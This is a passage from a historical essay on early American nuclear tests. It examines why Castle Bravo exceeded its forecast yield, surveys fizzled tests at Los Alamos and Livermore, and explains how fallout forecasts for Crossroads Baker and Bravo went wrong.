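An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit for the energies of single nuclei and particles. The tritium then fuses with deuterium from the same fuel:

$${}^{2}\mathrm{H} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H} \rightarrow {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + n + 17.6\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

The neutron carries away about 14 MeV of that energy and can hit another lithium-6 nucleus, producing more tritium. This cycle can at most replace the tritium it consumes, because each fusion releases one neutron and making each tritium nucleus uses one, so any neutron that escapes leaves one tritium nucleus unreplaced.

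According to the standard account, the designers counted only the lithium-6 as a source of tritium and treated the lithium-7 as inert. A slow neutron can't make tritium from lithium-7, but a fast one can:

$$n + {}^{7}\mathrm{Li} \rightarrow {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H} + n - 2.5\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

The minus sign means that the reaction absorbs energy, in this case 2.5 MeV. The neutron must arrive with almost 3 MeV, and a neutron from fusion has far more than that. The tritium produced releases 17.6 MeV if it fuses, and the leftover neutron can make more tritium from lithium-6. Designers of fusion power plants value lithium-7 today for the same reason.

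According to modern data, the supposedly inert lithium-7 is about ten times as likely as lithium-6 to produce tritium when hit by a 14 MeV neutron. More fusion would also have meant more fission, because the fast neutrons from fusion split uranium. Wellerstein, citing the historian Chuck Hansen, attributes 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons to fission.

This neat explanation has spread widely. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the miscalculation to scientists not realising how much the lithium fuel would contribute. Bates and Chadwick found the lithium-7 version in internal Los Alamos documents, in Bruce Tarter's history of Livermore, and in Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*, which quotes Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who was at the test site for Castle.

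A reader's comment under Wellerstein's article quotes a more dramatic version from Lorna Arnold's *Britain and the H-Bomb*, in which the designers ignored lithium-7, noticed their mistake at the last minute and sent a warning that reached the Pacific too late. Wellerstein replied that "ignored" could not be right. He reasoned that somebody must have made at least a preliminary estimate of how lithium-7 would burn, because well before Bravo, Los Alamos was planning to test a fuel that relied far more on it.

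The standard account also makes a demanding quantitative claim. Suppose that a forecast leaves out one contribution and gets everything else right. The share of the real yield that the missing contribution must supply is

$$s = 1 - \frac{Y_{\text{forecast}}}{Y_{\text{measured}}}$$

To account for all of Bravo's excess over the predicted 6 megatons, lithium-7 would have had to supply 9 of the 15 megatons, or 60%, including all the fusion and fission that its tritium and neutrons caused. If the yield was only twice the forecast, the share would still be half.

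### What physicists knew about the reaction

During the war, Los Alamos measured how neutrons interact with lithium, but at energies too low to make tritium from lithium-7. Experimenters could not observe that reaction until they had good sources of neutrons above about 5 MeV. According to Bates and Chadwick, serious interest in how 14 MeV neutrons interact with lithium began in 1953.

One of the first journal papers on tritium production from lithium-7 happened to come out on 1 March 1954, the day of the Bravo test. In it, G. M. Frye of Los Alamos studied the charged particles released when 14 MeV neutrons hit lithium, and estimated a cross section of 50 millibarns for one of the reactions by which lithium-7 produces tritium. On 14 July, R. G. Thomas, also of Los Alamos, estimated 325 ± 75 millibarns for all such reactions combined. The value in today's standard American data library is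 302 millibarns. Thomas's estimate was more than six times Frye's partly because Frye's covered only one reaction.

Thomas needed hardly any new measurements for his estimate. A fast neutron that bounces off a lithium-7 nucleus can leave it in an excited state. In the lowest such state, the nucleus emits the extra energy as a gamma ray and remains lithium-7. In the higher states, it has enough energy to break into helium and tritium. To measure how often fast neutrons excite the nucleus, experimenters put a neutron source in the middle of a sphere of the material and compared the neutrons that came out with those from the bare source. In his report, Thomas quoted a total cross-section of about 410 millibarns for these collisions. He then used theory and other experiments to work out how they divided among the possible outcomes.

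Experimenters soon confirmed the estimate. Late in 1954 M. E. Wyman exposed lithium to a known number of neutrons, extracted the tritium and counted its radioactive decays in a gas-filled detector. Wyman measured a cross section of about 300 millibarns.

Physicists had catalogued the excited states of lithium-7 by 1952. Bates and Chadwick conclude that by 1954 people knew enough to have expected the reaction. Thomas had an advantage over anyone working before March 1954, because Bravo had given the laboratory a reason to study lithium closely. But Wyman's measurement showed that he had not simply chosen a number that would explain the explosion. A physicist who had asked the same question in 1953 could probably have come close to the same answer.

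If lithium-7 caused the overshoot, better reasoning could have prevented at least most of the surprise at Bravo, because the designers would have had most of the necessary data but failed to put them together.

### The calculations of 2024

Bates and Chadwick, both at Los Alamos, report that calculations with the laboratory's modern weapons codes contradict the standard account. In these calculations, lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to Bravo's yield. The result went against what their laboratory had long believed, so they asked Livermore for an independent check. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's codes on the same problem and got similar results.

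They call the original treatment of lithium-7 very crude, but they object to the inference that a crude treatment of one reaction must have caused a factor-of-two error in the predicted yield.

The lithium-7 reaction could add so little despite its large cross section because the cross section is that large only for fast neutrons. A 14 MeV neutron loses energy as it collides with other nuclei, and once it falls below about 3 MeV it can no longer break up lithium-7. Lithium-6 becomes a better target as neutrons slow down, with a cross section for making tritium of about 3 barns at 0.25 MeV and more than 900 barns for the slowest neutrons. Some tritium also comes from pairs of deuterium nuclei that fuse with each other. Tritium from any source adds to the yield only if it fuses before the fuel flies apart. Physicists therefore have to calculate the whole explosion to find out how much lithium-7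 mattered, and in 1954 they could do this only roughly.

Readers outside the laboratories have to take the new result largely on trust, because the article gives no figure for lithium-7's contribution and refers to an internal Los Alamos report of March 2024 for the calculation. It also does not include how closely the modern codes reproduce the 15-megaton yield. If they reproduce it well, they presumably include whatever the old calculations missed, and their result for lithium-7 is more credible. Livermore's check makes a programming error unlikely, but it is less useful for detecting a misconception that both laboratories share, because they rely on many of the same measurements and past tests.

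There are still good reasons to believe the result. Physicists can run a code with and without the lithium-7 reaction and compare the yields. They now know the reaction's cross section well, so it should contribute little error. The standard account needs lithium-7 to supply at least half the yield, so it could be right only if the codes were badly wrong. The laboratory also had little to gain from replacing a tidy explanation with an admission that it doesn't know.

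Bates and Chadwick speculate that errors in the equations of state may have made the prediction too low. Each fusion requires two nuclei to meet, so at a given temperature the rate of fusion in a given volume rises with the square of the density. If the equation of state makes a material too hard to compress, the calculation will therefore predict too little fusion. Designers in 1954 had to extrapolate from measurements at much lower pressures than those in a thermonuclear explosion. Weapons development moved fast in the mid-1950s, and few documents explain how Los Alamos resolved the discrepancy.

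Timing probably helped the lithium-7 account become so well established at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the device. Soon after Bravo, the laboratory restudied lithium and found that the reaction was much more likely than Frye's figure suggested. Correcting this large error would raise the calculated yield, so anyone looking for a cause could easily have stopped there. To test the explanation properly, they would have had to repeat the calculation with the new cross section and everything else unchanged, and the computers of 1954 were poorly suited to that.

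### Evidence from Romeo and Union

Romeo is the best evidence for the old account. Its fuel contained a larger share of lithium-7 than Bravo's, so it might have been expected to perform poorly if lithium-7 were nearly inert. According to Wellerstein, people at Los Alamos did expect that. The device instead produced 11 megatons, 2.8 times the original forecast.

The Union test is the best evidence against the lithium-7 explanation, and checking this doesn't require a weapons code. Nearly all of the lithium in Union's fuel was lithium-6, so a forecast that left out lithium-7 should have been almost right. Union was forecast to yield 3 to 4 megatons but yielded 6.9. By the formula above, the contribution missing from the forecast supplied between 42% and 57% of the yield, which the small amount of lithium-7 could not have produced. Something else made the forecast for Union too low by about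 a factor of two, and the same thing could have affected Bravo.

The three tests fall in the order that the lithium-7 account predicts. Romeo had the most lithium-7 and the largest overshoot, followed by Bravo and then Union. This is weak evidence, because three tests would fall in that order by chance one time in six, the forecasts were rough, and the devices differed in other ways besides their lithium. But both causes may have contributed, with a common error roughly halving all three forecasts and neglect of lithium-7 making Romeo's worse. Bates and Chadwick report calculations only for Bravo, so their result doesn't rule this out.

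Romeo may also have exceeded its predicted yield for reasons unrelated to lithium-7. The designers forecast a low yield because they were unsure of an untried fuel, and they may have been too pessimistic about several aspects of it. Comparable modern calculations for Romeo and Union would help to settle this, since a lithium-7 error should be large only in Romeo, while a more general error should appear in both.

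On the present evidence, lithium-7 was probably not the main cause of Bravo's extra yield. Calculations from two laboratories and the comparison with Union support this conclusion, while the case against it rests mostly on recollections and a plausible mechanism. The true cause remains unknown and may have been in the data, the model or the computation. Bravo is therefore not a clear example of designers failing to reason from data they already had, although historians have often presented it as one. If the designers did overlook the lithium-7 reaction, that was a real failure of reasoning, but it probably led them to miss only a small part of the yield.

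### The upper limit of 15 megatons

Section 3.4 of Kunkle and Ristvet's history shows that 6 megatons was close to the most probable yield and that Bravo's designers had also calculated a much higher limit. Some accounts nevertheless treat 6 megatons as the most anyone thought Bravo could produce. Wellerstein, for example, calls it the "maximum predicted yield" in the article in which he posted a copy of the history, which he had not yet read in full.

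The scientists preparing the test had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit on the yield. On 18 February 1954 the laboratory radioed Graves and Ogle a most probable yield and an upper limit of 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Arnold's story of a last-minute warning may be a distorted memory of this message, although the message arrived in time and, as far as Kunkle and Ristvet describe it, did not mention lithium-7.

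The limit affected how the task force prepared, because its policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and "things" against the most probable one. In December 1953, while still pressing the designers for an official figure, Ogle told planners to use his own limit, above 15 megatons, when they decided how far aircraft should stay from the explosion. When Bravo went off, a B-36 bomber on a measurement flight was about 18 kilometres away. Kunkle and Ristvet think that Ogle's caution may have saved lives.

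Martin and Rowland report that Bravo's blast badly damaged the evacuated camp on Eneman, about 14 nautical miles across the lagoon. A short circuit there then started a fire that destroyed much of the scientific equipment. After the test, the staff had to live on ships because fallout had made the islands too radioactive. The planners also worried that later shots would wreck a device already standing on Eneman, so they moved Romeo to the crater Bravo had left, which was farther from the island.

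Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Defense Department agency, and their history often defends the task force against its critics. But here they cite messages dated before the test, which are better evidence than later recollections. Their account is compatible with Martin and Rowland's statement that the yield was "much greater than expected", because the yield was two and a half times the most probable figure but still within the range the designers had considered possible.

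Trinity's yield, like Bravo's, was far above the planners' best estimate and close to the limit they had used for safety. Two tests are too few to show that forecasts were usually too low, and Koon yielded less than predicted. But they suggest that designers knew a yield could far exceed their forecast, even when they did not know what might cause it.

The limit also bears on the lithium-7 question. In February 1954 nobody at Los Alamos had a good value for the cross section, yet the designers could obtain 15 megatons from their calculations. They may have assumed that more of the fuel would burn, which could give that yield without any reaction they had overlooked. Or they may have allowed generously for lithium-7, which would mean they had not treated it as inert. Either way, they had recognised that the yield might be 15 megatons, but considered it unlikely until the test produced it.

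## Failed designs in the early American test series

Castle Bravo released far more energy than its designers expected, but several other early American tests released far less than expected. Livermore's first three devices, Ruth and Ray in Nevada in 1953 and Koon at Bikini in 1954, all failed. Los Alamos had much more experience but also had failures. One of its devices produced almost no nuclear energy in 1951, and another exploded with the force of 55 tons of TNT in a 1957 safety test that should have released almost no energy.

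### How designers recognise and diagnose a fizzle

People watching a test can sometimes recognise a fizzle immediately. Wally Decker, a young engineer who watched Ruth, remembered seeing only "a small speck of light on the horizon", according to a fifty-year history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Instruments give a proper estimate of the yield. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, described one method to Palevsky in *Interview with Herbert F. York* (2007). The light from a nuclear explosion brightens, dims and brightens again. The time before it dims depends on the yield, so observers hundreds of miles away can work out the yield by timing the dip.

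The yield doesn't show what went wrong, so designers also predict what should happen at earlier stages. For Operation Buster-Jangle, a Nevada series in the autumn of 1951, Conrad Longmire and Ted Taylor of Los Alamos calculated the yield, transit time and alpha of every device (Hopkins and Killian, *Nuclear Weapons Testing at the Nevada Test Site*, 2011). Transit time is the interval between the firing signal and a chosen point in the chain reaction, and alpha is the rate at which fissions multiply. A wrong transit time suggests that the problem began with the explosives or the compression. If the transit time is right but alpha is low, designers look for something that slowed the chain reaction. Radioactive debris shows how much of the material split and how strongly the explosives had compressed it.

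In a thermonuclear device the secondary can also fail. Experimenters measure how much fusion took place by counting the 14 MeV neutrons it produces, which are far more energetic than most fission neutrons. The spread in their energies shows how hot the fuel became. If the primary performed normally but few of these neutrons appeared, the fault was in the secondary.

Ruth's explosion was too weak to trigger many of the instruments around it, although Hopkins and Killian report useful data from the most important ones. Experimenters in the 1953 series connected the main instruments to interlocks that prevented the device from firing if those instruments weren't working, because a failure without data would have taught the designers very little.

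### Ruth and Ray

Livermore opened in September 1952 and tested its first design, Ruth, on 31 March 1953. Edward Teller, who directed the laboratory's weapons work, wanted to replace uranium metal with a hydride made of uranium and deuterium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen. Teller apparently hoped that fusion fuel mixed in with the fission fuel would ignite, according to *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (Physics and History, 2020) by Tom Ramos, a Livermore physicist and historian. The laboratory's own history adds that the approach offered hope of smaller, more efficient bombs. Los Alamos had studied the concept in the 1940s and rejected it as unpromising. Hopkins and Killian think it was still worth some effort, but say that as a first design it "clearly had a high risk of giving a disappointing yield".

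The designers aimed for only 1 to 2 kilotons because they mainly wanted to measure how the hydride behaved, and they were not at all sure of getting that yield. The yield they calculated changed a good deal during the preparations. When a safety official asked for the maximum, a Livermore engineer answered 30 kilotons, so the test organisation put the device on a 300-foot tower.

The official figure for Ruth's yield is about 200 tons, and Ramos's is about 80. A nuclear test normally vaporised its tower, but more than half of Ruth's remained standing, according to the deputy test director's report, quoted in Livermore's magazine S&TR (2002).

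Ray followed on 11 April with a slightly different hydride and also yielded about 200 tons. According to Hopkins and Killian, the plan had been for a 50-foot tower, but the test director doubled the height because the yield was so uncertain. Legend has it that Livermore chose a 100-foot tower this time to make sure that nothing would be left.

Whether Ray was a fizzle depends on the definition. Livermore's own history calls it one, and York recalled that both explosions were smaller than expected, "and we expected small". The hobby website Sonicbomb says that Ray did not count as a failure, but its yield of 200 tons was well below the 0.5 to 1 kiloton that the site gives as the prediction.

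*Operation Upshot–Knothole*, an online summary of the series, attributes Ruth's failure to the deuterium, which slowed the neutrons more than expected. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the next nucleus, so the chain reaction completes fewer doublings before the material flies apart. Ramos, who had read about three dozen documents on the hydrides from the time, told a reader he wasn't surprised that the calculation was so far off, because nobody had good equations of state for these compounds. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, did extensive calculations to fill the gap. The same gap had perplexed Richard Feynman when he tried to evaluate a hydride bomb during the war.

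More careful calculation would probably not have produced the right yield for Ruth, because the necessary data did not exist, but it might have persuaded the designers not to build the device. Physicists had known since the 1930s that hydrogen slows neutrons, Los Alamos had already judged the concept a poor one, and the estimate kept changing, which was itself a warning. A fizzle was even easier to predict for Ray, because it was nearly identical to Ruth, which had already fizzled.

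### Castle Koon

Livermore's first thermonuclear test, Koon, on 7 April 1954, was a much more expensive failure. Its designers expected a yield of about 1 megaton, with a range from roughly a third of a megaton to 3.5 megatons. After Bravo, forecasters raised the expected yield to 1.5 megatons. Koon yielded 110 kilotons, so the change made its forecast worse, although the same kind of correction improved the forecasts for Romeo and Union.

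Los Alamos had shown with the Mike test in 1952 that a two-stage hydrogen bomb could work, but Teller went back to an older idea of his own. Ramos writes in *Koon* (Physics and History, 2020) that neither he nor the physicists he consulted could be sure why. Harold Brown led the Livermore group that turned the idea into a device. As its calculations improved, the group changed the design so much that Teller worried about losing the original concept. Livermore therefore built two devices. The one for the Echo test stayed close to Teller's concept, and the one for the Koon test was based on the group's calculations. Livermore had no proven fission device of its own to use as a primary, so Brown's group borrowed one from Los Alamos.

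York told Palevsky that only the primary went off. He was on a plane with Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, when they saw the flash reflected in the clouds, and both thought it looked small. He said his staff had doubted the idea beforehand: "None of us thought it was all that great but we went ahead".

According to later accounts, Koon had a simple design defect that let energy from the primary heat the fusion fuel too early, which stopped the fuel from burning properly. If they are right, Koon is the one of these failures that careful calculation would most likely have prevented. It involved no new physical process, and the designers knew that the primary would emit a great deal of energy in several forms. They had to work out how and when each form would affect the secondary.

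This judgement warrants caution. The defect looked simple once measurements had shown which part of the device had failed, but before the test it was one of many effects that a small group with slow computers had limited time to study. The device that failed was also the one the group had repeatedly corrected by calculation. The calculations either left out the early heating or greatly underestimated it, and published accounts don't say which. Leaving it out would have been a model error, whereas better data or finer computation might have been enough to correct an underestimate.

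### Failures at Los Alamos

Livermore's staff were mostly young physicists from Berkeley, and the laboratory was barely a year and a half old when Koon fizzled. Inexperience may not fully explain the failures, however, because Los Alamos also had disappointing tests, beginning with Buster Able in October 1951.

Able first failed on 19 October, when the countdown reached zero and nothing happened. Four men climbed the 100-foot tower to disarm the device, unsure whether it might still go off. They found that part of an electrical connector had shrunk and turned, which blew a fuse before any power reached the bomb. Meade (2021) notes in *Buster-Jangle* that a similar misfire forced another climb in May 1952. Misfires like these reveal faults in wiring and procedure rather than mistakes about nuclear physics.

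The repaired device exploded on 22 October with a tiny nuclear yield, officially less than 100 tons. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive gives less than one pound, against a prediction of 200 tons, and calls Able the first actual failure of an American nuclear device. Taylor had designed the device to explore how little fissile material could produce an appreciable explosion.

Hopkins and Killian reject the word "fizzle" and call Able a physics experiment whose results were "neither particularly surprising nor disappointing" to the scientists at Los Alamos. Outsiders can't check their source, a committee document from July 1952 that is still secret, and Hopkins had worked at the laboratory. The two accounts may be compatible, since a designer working so close to the threshold could have given 200 tons as the calculated yield while thinking it quite possible that the device would produce almost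 nothing.

The yield of such a device is very sensitive to the number of doublings in its chain reaction. In an idealised reaction, a yield of 200 tons takes about 75 doublings and a yield of one pound about 56, so a quarter too few doublings reduces the yield by a factor of 400,000. Ruth stopped only two or three doublings short of its target. The size of a shortfall is therefore a poor guide to how badly the designers misunderstood their device. Better calculation could have narrowed the uncertainty in Able's yield, but the test would still have been a gamble because tiny errors in the inputs decided the outcome.

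Los Alamos also had milder shortfalls. Its Nancy test of March 1953 yielded 24 kilotons instead of the predicted 35 to 40, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Several other yields in that series also differed from the predictions. This worried Los Alamos because some of the hydrogen bombs it was about to test in Operation Castle might have the same problem. Published accounts don't explain the discrepancies well enough to show whether better calculations would have removed them.

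### Pascal-A

A weapon can also fail a test by exploding too strongly. In a crash or fire, the conventional explosive in an implosion weapon might go off at a single point instead of all around at once. Designers want such an accident to release practically no nuclear energy, and they check this with a one-point safety test, in which they set off the explosive at one point.

Los Alamos carried out one of these tests, Pascal-A, at the bottom of an open shaft in Nevada on 26 July 1957. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers predicted a nuclear yield of one or two pounds of TNT, but the device produced 55 tons. The official record lists the yield only as "slight". A jet of fire shot hundreds of feet out of the shaft.

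The Pascal-A explosion was at least 50,000 times as large as predicted, equivalent to about 16 extra doublings. Like Able, the device was close to the threshold for a chain reaction, but this time the designers had underestimated how far the reaction would go. One-point detonation is especially hard to calculate. In a normal implosion everything moves inwards evenly, so a program can treat the device as symmetrical and follow the motion in one direction. Detonation at one point makes the motion lopsided, which takes far more computing power to calculate. The IBM 701 that Livermore received in 1954, one of the fastest machines of its day, had a memory of 2,048 words. The designers' mistake probably had more to do with this limited computing power than with overlooking something, and a designer with a modern computer would have had a much better chance of seeing the danger.

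### How the laboratories responded

Both laboratories usually responded to a bad result by changing the next test. York cancelled Echo after Koon fizzled, which angered Teller. By other accounts, the Echo device had the same defect, and Bravo's success with solid fuel had made Echo's liquid fuel obsolete. After Nancy, Los Alamos modified the design, and the Simon test a month later yielded 43 kilotons. The laboratory asked for an extra test, Climax, to investigate the other discrepancies before Castle. President Eisenhower approved it on 27 May 1953, and it took place eight days later.

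The failures also changed who was in charge at Livermore and what they worked on. After Ruth and Ray, the head of the fission group left for a job in Los Angeles, and York put the physicist John Foster in charge of the group, which Physics and History's *Mr. Innovation* (2020) calls demoralised. After Koon, Bradbury suggested making Livermore subordinate to Los Alamos, and Isidor Rabi, then chairman of the government's main scientific advisory committee on atomic energy, called its work at Castle "amateurish". Within months Brown and Foster told the staff that they would no longer follow the direction Teller had set. Livermore's first success was the Tesla test on 1 March 1955, which yielded about 7 kilotons according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025).

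The laboratory continued to take risks. From its first day, York had told his staff to work on extremes, such as the largest, smallest and lightest weapons they could think of, without waiting for the military to ask. Officials in Washington accepted that some of these would fail. York remembered them saying that "you can't make progress without making mistakes". The approach eventually produced the Polaris submarine missile's compact warhead, which Livermore first tested successfully in 1958.

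This policy made sense only because tests were readily available. In the early 1950s the Nevada site could fire a device about once a week, a pace that the deputy test director described as leisurely. Bradbury and his colleague William Ogle wrote in 1951 that the site had made test explosions a very effective supplement to theory. Designers who can test an idea within months have less reason to spend years calculating and more reason to try ideas that will probably fail. The fizzles of the 1950s therefore show how often ambitious designs failed when designers could tolerate failure. Designers who had to get a weapon right without testing it would have chosen more conservative designs and would probably have failed less often.

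Fizzles continued even after designers had gained experience. The designers of the 1957 Charleston test expected a yield of 50 to 100 kilotons, but the second stage did not ignite and the device yielded 12 kilotons, according to the photographer Michael Light's notes to a collection of test photographs.

### How often American tests failed

No reliable published source gives the share of American tests that failed. The United States carried out 1,054 tests (Blume, 2022, *U.S. nuclear testing's devastating legacy lingers, 30 years after moratorium*), but most of their predicted yields are still secret. The table lists the tests described here whose predicted yields are public.

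| Test | Laboratory | Predicted yield | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buster Able, 1951 | Los Alamos | 200 tons | Under 1 pound (officially under 100 tons) |
| Nancy, 1953 | Los Alamos | 35–40 kilotons | 24 kilotons |
| Ruth, 1953 | Livermore | 1–2 kilotons | 0.2 kilotons |
| Ray, 1953 | Livermore | 0.5–1 kiloton | 0.2 kilotons |
| Koon, 1954 | Livermore | 1 megaton, later 1.5 | 0.11 megatons |
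| Pascal-A, 1957 | Los Alamos | 1–2 pounds | 55 tons |
| Charleston, 1957 | Livermore | 50–100 kilotons | 12 kilotons |

The United States carried out 49 tests from Trinity to the end of Operation Castle. By a rough count, four of them (Able, Ruth, Ray and Koon) are known to have fizzled, or about 8%. All three of Livermore's tests fizzled, compared with at most one of the 46 by Los Alamos. The difference is too large to be chance, but inexperience doesn't account for all of it. Ruth and Ray tried essentially the same idea, which Los Alamos had rejected, and many of the Los Alamos tests used proven designs or small changes to them.

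Secrecy probably makes the count too low. For most underground tests the official list gives only a broad range, such as less than 20 kilotons, which doesn't show whether the device worked or fizzled. A word like "slight" can hide a result as alarming as Pascal-A's. Moderate shortfalls are the easiest to miss, because they still destroy the tower and outsiders can recognize them only if someone publishes the predicted yield. Secrecy could also raise the count if outsiders mistook an experiment with a deliberately tiny yield for a failure. Hopkins and Killian write that after Able, people at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, worried that the public might see the device as a dud or a fizzle.

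During Castle, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, imposed a news blackout on the tests. Reporters knew Teller as the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, and according to Ramos they wrongly credited the successful explosions to him and to Livermore, whose only device in the series had fizzled.

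## Fallout, electromagnetic pulse and radiation belts: effects seen only after explosions

A bomb can produce the expected yield and still affect its surroundings in ways nobody forecast. In 1946 an underwater explosion at Bikini left a fleet of target ships too radioactive to clean. In 1954 Bravo's fallout, the radioactive material that drops out of a nuclear cloud, reached inhabited atolls that forecasters had thought safe. In 1962 an explosion in space put out street lights in Hawaii and disabled satellites. These effects arose in the sea, the air and the Earth's magnetic field, so experimenters could not have found them by testing a bomb's parts.

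### Crossroads Baker

In 1946 the US Navy anchored about 90 target ships in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll and exploded two bombs among them in Operation Crossroads. Both were implosion bombs of the kind used at Trinity, and they worked as expected. The first, Able, exploded in the air on 1 July. Most of its radioactive material rose with the hot cloud, and crews were back on many of the surviving ships within about a day. The second, Baker, exploded about 27 metres under water on 25 July.

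This time the water trapped most of the radioactive material. The explosion threw up a huge column of water, and when it collapsed, radioactive mist rolled outwards from its foot and over the fleet. Planners had expected radioactive water near the explosion but not mist that would coat the ships, and the Navy had no plan for cleaning them. Sailors tried hoses, soap and lye, but the fission products had lodged in paint, rust, wood and rope. Stafford Warren, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, also found plutonium that the crews' Geiger counters could not detect. The Navy stopped the cleaning on 10 August, cancelled a third test and eventually sank most of the ships.

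Physicists could calculate from the yield how much radioactive material the underwater Baker test would produce. Where that material went depended on how the column of water broke up and fell, and Trinity gave no information about this because it was fired on a tower in the desert. A large enough conventional explosion under water might have revealed the mist formed by the falling water, but it would not have shown how firmly fission products stick to a ship.

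### The forecast for Bravo

Before the ten-megaton Mike test of 1952, planners carefully considered how so large an explosion might affect the Earth. Kunkle and Ristvet describe a meeting in Chicago on whether it could set off an underwater landslide and a tsunami, and two studies of whether its dust could cool the climate. Afterwards Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, suggested that large explosions might start typhoons. Other experts judged all these dangers remote, and they were right, as the wartime physicists had been when they calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The planners also took fallout seriously and evacuated Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, for Mike.

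Searchers could account for only about 5% of the debris from Mike, and many experts wrongly concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins about 18 kilometres above the Marshall Islands. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) points to a simpler explanation for much of the gap: the wind blew most of the fallout north over the open sea, where nobody mapped it. Reassured by the experts' conclusion and working with a smaller budget, the planners of Operation Castle decided to avoid evacuating islanders if they could. Pate proposed giving less weight to the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands, but the task force kept the rule.

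The forecasters treated Bravo's debris as a cylinder 24 kilometres wide, reaching from the reef to the base of the stratosphere. They calculated where it would land by assuming that particles sank through the winds at each height at about 1.5 kilometres an hour. For safety, they counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included smaller particles than before and widened the danger zone downwind. But at that speed a particle takes 12 hours to fall 18 kilometres, so the calculation left out everything that started in the stratosphere. The forecasters wrongly assumed that any such debris would arrive too thinly spread and too decayed to matter, and their safety margins did not allow for this error.

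### The contaminated atolls

Bravo exploded at 6:45 a.m. on 1 March and lifted some ten million tons of pulverised coral. Within about five minutes the cloud had risen to 35 kilometres, and after ten minutes its head was 120 kilometres across and still spreading. At about ten o'clock people on Rongelap, roughly 200 kilometres to the east, noticed a fine powder falling. Billiet Edmond, the schoolteacher there, watched it turn the leaves of the coconut trees white.

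The task force was slow to understand what had happened. On Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station, an automatic radiation detector went off its scale that afternoon. Officers on the command ship doubted the detector because an aircraft tracking the cloud had reported clean air when it should have been near Rongerik. The aircraft had changed its route and never passed the atoll. Orders for two more survey flights then sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. The next morning, a radiation monitor flew in and began evacuating Rongerik on his own initiative.

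The table gives Kunkle and Ristvet's figures for external gamma radiation, in roentgens. Without treatment, a dose of 400 to 500 roentgens over a short time kills about half the people exposed to it. The task force's limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens.

| Atoll | People | Estimated dose (roentgens) | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongerik | 28 servicemen | 78 | 2 March |
| Rongelap | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
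| Ailinginae | 18 from Rongelap, fishing | 80 | 3 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | 401 | 13 over a lifetime | None |

These groups add up to 665, the number of "island residents" that Kunkle and Ristvet count as overexposed. The total therefore seems to include the American servicemen and the people of Ailuk, whom nobody evacuated. Commanders expected a lifetime dose of just under 20 roentgens on Ailuk and thought it would cause no medical problems. Two ships were free to collect the islanders, and Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that moving them on 4 March would have cut their dose to a third.

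Many of the people from Rongelap felt sick. Within weeks some had burns where the powder had touched their skin, and some lost hair. They could not go home until 1957. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*. The task force learned that the boat had been there only from press reports on 16 March. One of its crew later died, though Wellerstein notes that people still dispute whether radiation or medical treatment killed him.

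### Why the forecast failed

On 31 March Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told the press that the wind had shifted. Wellerstein gives the same explanation, but Kunkle and Ristvet reject it. The important high winds differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, within the normal error, though in an unlucky direction. Some lower winds did blow towards Rongelap, but they could have moved debris at most about 30 kilometres that way before it sank into the trade winds, which carried it back to Bikini.

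According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the forecasters calculated fallout from a 24-kilometre column, but most of it fell from a cloud in the stratosphere about 160 kilometres wide. If the forecast danger zone is widened to match, it includes both Rongelap and Rongerik. Some of the grains on Rongelap were half a millimetre across. Grains that large fall quickly even through the stratosphere, where fine volcanic dust can stay for months because the air hardly mixes.

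Later tests support this account. Oceanographers mapped the fallout from the Yankee test by sampling the sea. The pattern matched a model in which about 90% of the fallout came from the head of the cloud, and contradicted one that put 80% of the radioactivity in the stem. In 1956, aircraft flew through test clouds and measured dose rates five to ten times as high in the head as in the stem.

Kunkle and Ristvet also deny that Bravo's unexpectedly high yield was the root cause of the fallout on the atolls. They compare Bravo with Union, whose yield of 6.9 megatons was close to the yield predicted for Bravo. Union's cloud also reached the stratosphere and was 72 kilometres wide within ten minutes. They conclude that the atolls would have received fallout even if Bravo had performed as predicted.

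This is convincing about whether fallout would have reached the atolls, but less so about how much. Union's cloud was much narrower than Bravo's, and a smaller yield usually means fewer fission products. Anyone who had stayed on Rongelap throughout would have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo and 3.4 from Union. Part of this difference arose because Union exploded on a barge in deep water and lifted less coral. Koon, which exploded on land, would have given the same person 6 roentgens even though it fizzled. The winds also varied between tests, so these figures don't show what a six-megaton Bravo would have done. It would probably still have overexposed people on Rongelap, but less severely.

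Scaling up earlier results would not have warned the forecasters. Months before Bravo, a Navy laboratory scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion on the ground in Nevada, and the result placed the inhabited atolls far from danger. But there had been a hint in July 1953, when Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling aircraft at Mike, reported possible fallout from the stratospheric part of its cloud. Within a week of Bravo, analysts repeated the forecast with debris from the cloud's head included, and the predicted fallout covered the atolls. They could have run the same calculation before the test as a worst case. It would have shown who was at risk if the theory of a stratospheric trap was wrong, though not how much debris would fall.

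### Starfish Prime and the electromagnetic pulse

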